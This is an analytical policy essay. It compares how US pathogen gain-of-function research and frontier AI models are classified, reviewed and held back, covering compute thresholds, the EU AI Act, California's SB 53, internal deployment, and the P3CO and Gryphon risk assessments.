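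Officials who review pathogen research have the most power at the start, when refusing funding can prevent a dangerous organism from being made. Under the AI rules, officials can only stop a model at the last stage, and only in the EU. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists model recalls among the enforcement actions available to the Commission since August 2026. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models without a licence, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. But the government used export controls, which are separate from the voluntary review.

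According to Gluck, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 but cannot stop a model's release. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that was vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes this "kill switch" requirement.

Late refusals are also harder to make. A scientist who is denied a grant has lost some weeks of writing, while a developer may have spent $100 million on computing for a model that a regulator wants to hold back. Officials know that the developer will probably fight that decision.

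### When an experiment surprises the scientist

The older "reasonably anticipated" test and the 2026 policy's "non-trivial likelihood" test both require forecasts, so some will be wrong even if everyone is careful and honest.

The 2026 definition covers research that "achieves" one of the seven listed outcomes, as well as research that seeks one or runs a substantial risk of it. Nobody can tell whether a project has achieved an outcome until the results are in. A project can therefore pass every check at the start and later become dangerous gain-of-function research without any change to its plan.

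The U.S. government therefore requires scientists to keep reclassifying their work, with different duties depending on what they find:

- If an unreviewed project turns out to be *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist should halt it, analyse its risks and benefits with the university's committee, and inform the funder. The policy sets no deadline.
- If a project that has already passed federal review becomes riskier, the scientist should halt it and notify the university and the funder, who decide whether it needs new safeguards or another review.
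- If any project may meet the definition of the banned category, the scientist must halt immediately and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours.

The 24-hour limit fixes one weakness of NIH's condition on the EcoHealth grant, which required "immediate" notice without defining "immediate." But the older condition had a clearer trigger, since it applied when a virus grew ten times better than its parent. Under the 2026 rule, the scientist must decide whether a result "may" meet a definition that depends on possible harm to society. Agencies could combine the two by giving each risky project a measurable stopping point as well as a reporting deadline.

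The penalties cover failure "to recognize and report" such research, so an honest scientist who overlooks the significance of a result could also be punished. Scientists and universities can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Grant terms must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money it paid because of false statements, and it would make such a lawsuit easier.

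These penalties may not produce prompt reports. A scientist who reports a banned result may lose the project, because agencies cannot fund research in that category, and the policy promises no leniency for coming forward. Staying silent risks a much larger loss, but only if someone finds out. The policy also gives no instructions about the organism, which the laboratory still has after the work stops.

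### When a model changes after training

Training compute involves much less guesswork. Under the European Commission's text of Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that a model will reach it. Because developers must estimate compute before the main run, the notice can be due well before training ends. The notice must give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer worked it out.

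Suppose a developer plans a main run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. Halfway through, it decides to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which brings the planned total to 1.1 × 10^25. The two-week notification period starts on the day of that decision, not on the day the training compute crosses the threshold.

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company also becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 once it has started a training run for which it intends to use enough compute to qualify. Ansari writes that training rules impose their obligations when the run is complete, but both of these laws apply earlier.

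A model's compute is known before training, but that figure does not show what the model will be able to do. CSIS links the White House's new interest in reviewing models before release to Anthropic's Mythos, which had a restricted release in April 2026 and could reportedly find thousands of software flaws by itself across major operating systems. Officials could not have told from Mythos's compute that they needed to review its hacking skills.

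A model's abilities can also grow after its developer has tested it. Besides the extra inference compute discussed earlier, Ansari points to *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools, keep a memory and work through a task in repeated steps. Adding it can turn a modest model into a capable agent without further training, so the model's status under a training-compute threshold would not change.

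The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to assess their models repeatedly. They run light tests at points they choose in advance, defined for example by time, training compute or the tools a model can use. They assess the risks fully before putting the model on the market, and give the AI Office a report by then. If they later make a deliberate change that materially alters the risk, they must finish a new assessment before releasing it. For their most capable models, they generally send an updated report at least every six months.

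SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or at the same time as it makes a new or "substantially modified" frontier model available to outsiders. The report can appear on the day of release, which leaves officials no time to respond beforehand. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue must include details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but don't have to include a risk assessment. Larger developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

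Under both sets of rules, the developer decides which changes are big enough to count. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a company that assesses a system in January and then adjusts it daily through February. By March the system's abilities may be very different, though the company has treated every adjustment as minor. For example, if a model's success rate on a hazardous task rises two percentage points a week, and the company ignores changes below five points, the rate will rise 20 points in ten weeks without a new report.

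Regulators could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each version with the last one they assessed, not with the one just before it. The EU code already moves toward this by requiring a company to update its report when the original justification no longer holds, but the company still judges whether that has happened.

### Use inside the company

A company may use its best model for months before anyone outside sees it, or may never release it. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that internal models may be able to edit code or start training runs. Their examples include a report by Anthropic's chief executive that AI was generating about 90% of the company's internal code.

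Whether the AI Act covers a company's internal use of its own models is an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Kwon and Casper think the act covers most internal use, because its preamble treats a model as on the market once the provider has built it into a system and put that system into service. Even so, the detailed report under the EU code is due only when a model goes on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office would mainly receive the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

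SB 53 covers internal use but leaves much to the company. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. They must also describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define "extensively". The state receives no test data to check the summaries against.

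Regulators also have to know which companies to ask. Kwon and Casper found a circular problem in a 2025 federal bill. The bill would have let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but only from companies they already knew were covered. New York reduces the problem by requiring large frontier developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The register identifies the companies but not the models they use internally.

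Oversight of pathogen research has a similar gap in private laboratories. An institution that receives federal life-science funding must report its privately funded dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research to the government every year, but a company without such funding is only encouraged to adopt equivalent oversight.

### Who decides

The scientist who designed an experiment usually understands it best and has the most to lose from a positive classification, because they want the grant. The university is less directly involved, and it must certify under penalty of law that each federal application is accurate. Its review committee needs at least five qualified members without conflicts of interest, but the university still benefits from the grant. The funder can compare many proposals, though it may have its own reasons to support a field.

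The independent federal body is the furthest removed from research funding. It must include specialists in biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and several other fields, name its members, and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. However, apart from the projects it audits, it reviews only those that somebody else has flagged as potentially dangerous.

Suppose 100 proposals in a year should be flagged, and scientists miss 20 of them. If universities catch half of the 20 and funders catch half of the rest, five get through. An audit of 25% of negative answers, the most the policy allows, would include about one of those five. In practice, more may get through, because the university and the funder both start from the scientist's description and may be misled by the same sentence.

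The audit could be more valuable for measuring how often scientists wrongly declare projects harmless. If the review body checked 2,000 randomly chosen negative answers and found 10 wrong, it could estimate an error rate of about 0.5% among such answers. But the policy permits audits without requiring them, and the annual public report has to cover only the body's recommendations.

There seems to be no published error rate yet for self-classification in either field. The evidence consists of individual cases, which suggest that researchers sometimes classify too broadly and sometimes too narrowly. Some researchers stopped work that the 2014 pause did not cover, while EcoHealth reportedly omitted a contrary finding when it argued that its viruses fell outside the pause.

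Officials also disagree about classification, as they reportedly did over NIH's suspension of tuberculosis studies in 2025. Moving the decision from the scientist to the funder removes one bias but does not clarify a vague definition.

AI developers have a simpler first question to answer, because they can count compute. Errors are more likely to come from what a company includes in the total, or from concealment, than from a bad forecast. The Commission can designate a model whose developer failed to notify it, but only if it learns about the model some other way. Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores with an average error of a factor of 2.2. An outsider using that method could not confidently tell a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP from one trained with 1.3 × 10^25, though only the larger is above the EU threshold.

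California's lawmakers anticipated part of this difficulty. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. A compute threshold lets developers tell early, but outsiders would find the answer hard to verify unless the company that owns the chips cooperates.

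Outside testing of AI models' abilities is still mostly optional. Illinois requires it, but lawmakers in California and then New York dropped similar requirements, according to CSIS. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release.

For the federal cyber review, the director of the NSA sets the threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The choice makes sense because the NSA knows more about hacking than almost any other agency. But it also uses those skills to gather intelligence, so its interest in a capable model goes beyond public safety. Unlike the independent pathogen body, the NSA does not have to publish an annual report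 on its recommendations.

### Published results and released weights

All these checks matter most before publication, because reclassifying the research later will not remove copies of the paper. The 2026 pathogen policy can halt an experiment within a day, but its advice to journals is voluntary. Editors "could consider" stricter review of papers on potential dangerous gain-of-function research. A scientist's risk plan may require a warning to the publisher before submission, but only if somebody has already flagged the project. Otherwise, the scientist can post the paper online without any editor reading it.

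A company cannot recall an AI model's weights once others have downloaded them. The EU code lists withdrawal and recall among the steps a company can take when a model's risks become unacceptable, but these work only for a model that runs on the company's own servers. Under the code, a company must protect a model's weights against theft until it deletes them or makes them available for download. The code also suggests withholding the weights at first and widening access in stages. For an open-weight model, that delay is the last period in which a test result can change who gets the model.

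## Did the definition or the weighing of risks and benefits decide what was scrutinised?

In US pathogen research, the definition mostly decided which projects received special review, and the weighing of risks and benefits decided what happened to the few that were reviewed. The two were not fully separate, because a formal risk assessment helped shape one of the definitions. In AI, by contrast, the only models the US government is publicly known to have held back were not covered by any definition when officials acted.

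### How to test the claim

In one sense the definition always decides, since officials weigh only the cases that the trigger selects. One way to compare the two stages is to imagine changing one while keeping the other fixed. The definition mattered a great deal if a different one would have brought many other projects under review, and the same reviewers, applying the same standards, would have altered or stopped them. If making the reviewers much stricter under the original definition would have changed more, the weighing mattered more.

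The claim that boundaries mattered more would be in doubt if funders picked out the same worrying projects whatever the wording, if reviewers approved everything a wider definition brought in, or if an analysis of risks and benefits had produced the definition.

### Twenty-one projects, then four

NIH applied two quite different definitions to much the same field within four years, which is the nearest thing to an experiment on this question. GAO's 2023 audit reports that NIH identified 21 projects or awards that the 2014 pause covered. Under the P3CO framework, HHS reviewed only four projects, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*. NIH had funded two of them in 2013, diverted the money to other work during the pause, and referred them for review in 2018. The other two were new projects, one reviewed in 2019 and one in 2024.

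The 2017 definition covered fewer projects than the pause, even though it applied to any pathogen and the pause applied only to influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The drop presumably came from the requirement that the resulting pathogen be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The comparison is imperfect because some of the 21 projects had probably ended by 2018, but that does not explain why so few new ones followed.

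| Trigger | What it caught | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, 2014 | 21 projects | Officials exempted 10, one at a time; two others went to P3CO review in 2018 |
| P3CO framework, from 2017 | 4 projects | Two funded with changes; one funded without its enhanced-pathogen work; one not funded |
| US export controls and requests, June 2026 | 3 AI models, none under a definition | All back or on general release by 9 July |
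| US pre-release framework, from August 2026 | No published count | Not published |

Agency heads' judgement released many of the projects that the 2014 definition had paused. They could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security", according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that 10 of the 21 projects received funding through exemptions. One of the first was a project by Stanley Perlman, a microbiologist at the University of Iowa, to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that scientists could test drugs and vaccines. Perlman told BuzzFeed News, for *The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses*, that the exemption came in January 2015, three months after the pause began. The pause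 covered greater pathogenicity in any mammal, which is presumably why it applied to a project on mice.

These exemptions are evidence against the claim that definitions mostly decided what was scrutinised. However, the test for granting them was only half of a benefit-risk assessment, because it covered how urgently the public needed the research but not how dangerous it was.

All four P3CO projects were also altered or refused after review, so the review was more than a formality. For the two bird flu projects from 2018, the group recommended changes and found that no safer method would answer the question equally well. Marc Lipsitch had objected to that criterion when HHS published the framework. He said some questions "can uniquely be answered with dangerous experiments", so the riskiest work could pass the test most easily. Richard Ebright complained that the framework did not require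 benefits to outweigh risks. A reviewer who shared their views would probably have refused both bird flu projects.

On these figures, a stricter reviewer using the 2017 definition would have changed the result for two projects, while the 2014 definition would have sent the same reviewers many more projects. But counting projects may mislead. Nobody knows the true risks, but if each of those two projects had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic, and each of the other 19 had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, the two would account for about ten times as much risk as the 19 together. In that case, the weighing of risks and benefits would have mattered more than the definition.

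Official accounts of the 2019 project differ. GAO reported in an audit that the review group found the project acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH funded it after a revision removed the enhanced-pathogen work. ASPR says the group found that work unacceptable as proposed. If GAO's account is right, that work was removed even though the reviewers would have allowed it.

### Referrals under the P3CO framework

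In the same audit, GAO compared the framework with five elements of effective oversight and found shortcomings in two, transparency and the ability to perform reviews. The department's group could review only what a funding agency sent it, and the agencies had no common standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO the phrase could mean "more likely than not" to some readers and "certain" to others. Officials at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) agreed the phrase was open to interpretation. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, although NIAID, which made every referral, had written its own guidance on applying them. The framework cited examples in NSABB's 2016 report, but GAO found that these only repeated the definition.

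HHS did not publish the names of the review group's members or an account of how the group applied its eight criteria. Officials said that staff had faced threats and that proposals were confidential. Outsiders know what happened to four projects but very little about the reasoning, so they cannot judge how well the group weighed risks against benefits.

NIH told GAO, for its 2026 report, that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 agents in the dual use policy. Four referrals look very few beside that figure, but it is a poor denominator because the 15 agents include toxins, which cannot cause a pandemic, and omit most influenza viruses and coronaviruses. GAO complained in 2023 that HHS could not be sure it was seeing everything it should, which is a weaker finding than a list of missed proposals would be.

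The 2026 report also describes a rule that excludes research by definition, without weighing its risks and benefits. ASPR funds research as well as coordinating reviews, and it will not fund an outside proposal if its panel finds that the work involves gain-of-function research. An identical proposal could have gone to NIAID and then to the department's reviewers.

### What is known about AI models

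The US government is publicly known to have held back three models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It acted in June 2026, before the NSA director's threshold for a "covered frontier model" was due. It did not use a definition to select these models, and it has not published any weighing of their benefits against their risks.

There is no public count of the models that have gone through the federal framework since August, and there seems to be none for the EU's systemic-risk category. State officials in California and New York do not review models before release.

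In Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026, a tenfold change in the compute threshold changes the number of models a rule covers by a factor of about three. But where officials set the threshold matters little, because it mainly determines who has to notify them and write documents. There seems to be no public example yet of a government delaying or refusing a model because it crossed a compute threshold.

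### The Gryphon assessment

The best evidence that analysis came first is from 2015 and 2016, when the US government commissioned a risk and benefit assessment before it settled on a permanent definition. NSABB advised on the design, and NIH hired Gryphon Scientific to carry it out. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, describes an eight-month study of modified influenza viruses and coronaviruses. The study estimated the risk from accidents quantitatively and the risk from theft or misuse partly quantitatively, and it assessed the benefits. *Additional Interview Data* (2016) reports that Gryphon Scientific also interviewed 86 people, including virologists, other researchers, and government and industry representatives.

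Gryphon measured the change in risk when laboratories work with a modified strain instead of a natural one. Suppose accidents with natural strain A would kill an average of 100 people a year, and accidents with a modified version would kill 110. For strain B, the figures are 1 and 20. Modifying B adds more risk, 19 extra deaths a year compared with 10 for A, even though modified A is more than five times as dangerous as modified B. This is the right comparison if laboratories will study the natural strains anyway, but it doesn't show whether the total risk is acceptable.

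The risk assessment distinguished between kinds of experiment. NSABB used it to conclude that other methods could not provide some of the knowledge gained, and to identify the small subset of research on which HHS based its 2017 definition. Part of the fall from 21 projects to four therefore resulted from the risk assessment, which counts against the view that boundaries mattered instead of analysis.

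Still, Gryphon's results did not determine NSABB's definition. The firm measured how much more dangerous a modification made a virus, while the definition was based on how dangerous the finished virus would be. The board had to choose the thresholds for "highly transmissible" and "highly virulent", and it left out immune evasion, which Gryphon had ranked among the riskiest changes.

The timing also leaves some doubt about how closely the definition followed the analysis. The minutes of NSABB's January meeting (NSABB, 2016) show that the board took up Gryphon's results and its own working group's draft recommendations at the same meeting. The working group had presumably seen earlier results, since the archive described in Pandora Report's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2024) includes a progress update. The questions for discussion at the meeting, listed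 in NSABB's *All Session I Presentations* (2016), included which studies were of greatest concern, "if any", and whether Gryphon had overstated or understated particular risks or benefits.

In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015), Klotz, a fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, complained of having less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages. He discussed only the chapter on accidents and worked largely from Gryphon's numbers. In December 2017, Lipsitch was still arguing that people underrated the chance that a laboratory infection would start a pandemic, because accidents come from human mistakes that good engineering does not prevent.

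Data on such mistakes are sparse. The Congressional Research Service notes that reporting rules vary between institutions and that no single repository collects laboratory incidents. This seriously weakens any estimate of how many people an accident would kill. It matters less for Gryphon's comparisons of natural and modified strains, because an error in the accident rate changes the estimated risk of both by the same factor and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

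Estimates of benefit are at least as hard to settle. GAO interviewed eight experts for its 2026 report. Four said that such research had helped lead to vaccines or treatments, and four disagreed. GAO had chosen some of the eight to represent opposing views, so the even split does not measure expert opinion overall. But ten years after the assessment, informed people still disagreed about whether the main practical benefit existed.

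The AI thresholds do not seem to be based on a comparable study. Officials reportedly set the 10^26 threshold just above the compute used to train the models of 2023, and they published no estimate of how harm rises with compute.

Officials sometimes weigh the burden of review itself, which can also change what gets reviewed. CDC kept the COVID-19 virus off the select agent list to avoid slowing the pandemic response. According to GAO, the law allows exemptions from the list's requirements for at most 60 days, which was little help in a pandemic that had lasted more than two years. In April 2021 an official at one institution volunteered information about planned research on hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses. This prompted CDC to add those hybrids to the list that November, after judging that doing so would not interfere with the response. In October 2022 researchers at Boston University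 posted results from a similar project on a hybrid of two COVID-19 strains. The list did not cover that hybrid because it contained nothing from the original SARS virus.

### Other explanations

Funders classified their own grants. NIAID decided which of its proposals to refer for review, and it judged that the EcoHealth coronavirus work fell outside the rules. Different people can reach different results from the same words, as reportedly happened with NIH's tuberculosis suspensions in 2025. But vague wording gives the funder more room for judgement. NIAID could argue about whether a virus was "reasonably anticipated" to become dangerous, but it could not have argued about whether the anthrax bacterium was on a list. So the definition still helps explain what was scrutinised, although a better one applied by the same people might have changed less than its drafters hoped.

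Limited capacity explains less. If HHS had reviewed 250 projects in a year at three and a half weeks each, about 17 reviews would have been running at any time, and HHS would have needed a much larger staff. That is a good reason to want a narrow definition, but it can't explain why only four projects arrived for review in the years the framework operated.

Politics played a large part in when rules changed and in which direction. Laboratory accidents preceded the 2014 pause, and opponents of California's SB 1047 got its scope narrowed before the governor vetoed it. In these cases politicians argued mostly about what a rule should cover, and much less about how reviewers should weigh benefits against risks. Politics therefore helped shape the definitions, which is a reason to doubt that they simply reflected the best evidence on hazard.

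At least for AI, the strongest alternative explanation for what was scrutinised is that officials used discretion without a definition. Commerce could restrict Anthropic's models because it already had export powers, and a definition of "covered frontier model" would not have stopped it. In pathogen research, officials mostly used discretion to release projects that the 2014 definition had caught.

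### Do people adjust to the line?

According to GAO, when NIAID's committee finds that a proposal needs department-level review, the applicant can go through that review, modify or remove the work that requires it, or submit a new proposal. The 2019 influenza project went ahead after its enhanced-pathogen work was removed. If an applicant drops a dangerous experiment, the definition has reduced the hazard without anyone weighing risks and benefits. But an applicant who only describes the expected result more cautiously avoids the review without reducing the hazard.

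According to the Congressional Research Service, HHS has not published how many projects, if any, applicants withdrew after referral. Proposals that scientists rewrote before submitting them left no public trace. The four referrals could therefore mean that few scientists wanted to do such work, or that many had learned to design projects that fell just outside the definition.

The 2014 pause also led scientists to postpone work. When it ended, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, whose bird flu experiments had helped start the controversy, said he hoped to resubmit proposals that officials had put on hold. Others stopped research that the pause did not cover, Gryphon found at the time.

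One claim of outright evasion has weak support. Mind Matters' *U.S. Moratorium(ish) on Gain-of-Function Research* (2021) repeats a Vanity Fair quotation from an unnamed NIH official, who said that since the moratorium "everyone's gone wink-wink" and done the research anyway. The official named no project in the quoted remarks, and the 10 exemptions could account for some of the research he described.

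The Congressional Research Service warns that strict rules might drive scientists to countries with fewer restrictions or to private laboratories, and that someone could manipulate a definition to keep research outside a policy. The biosafety staff whom Gillum and colleagues studied also feared that the 2024 policy would drive research elsewhere. These are predictions, and neither source documents a laboratory that moved.

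There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer keeping a model just under a threshold to escape a rule. The incentive to do so has been modest so far, and about a dozen developers appear to have crossed the EU's threshold anyway. A regulator could look for an unusual cluster of models slightly below it, but outsiders' estimates of training compute are too rough to reveal one.
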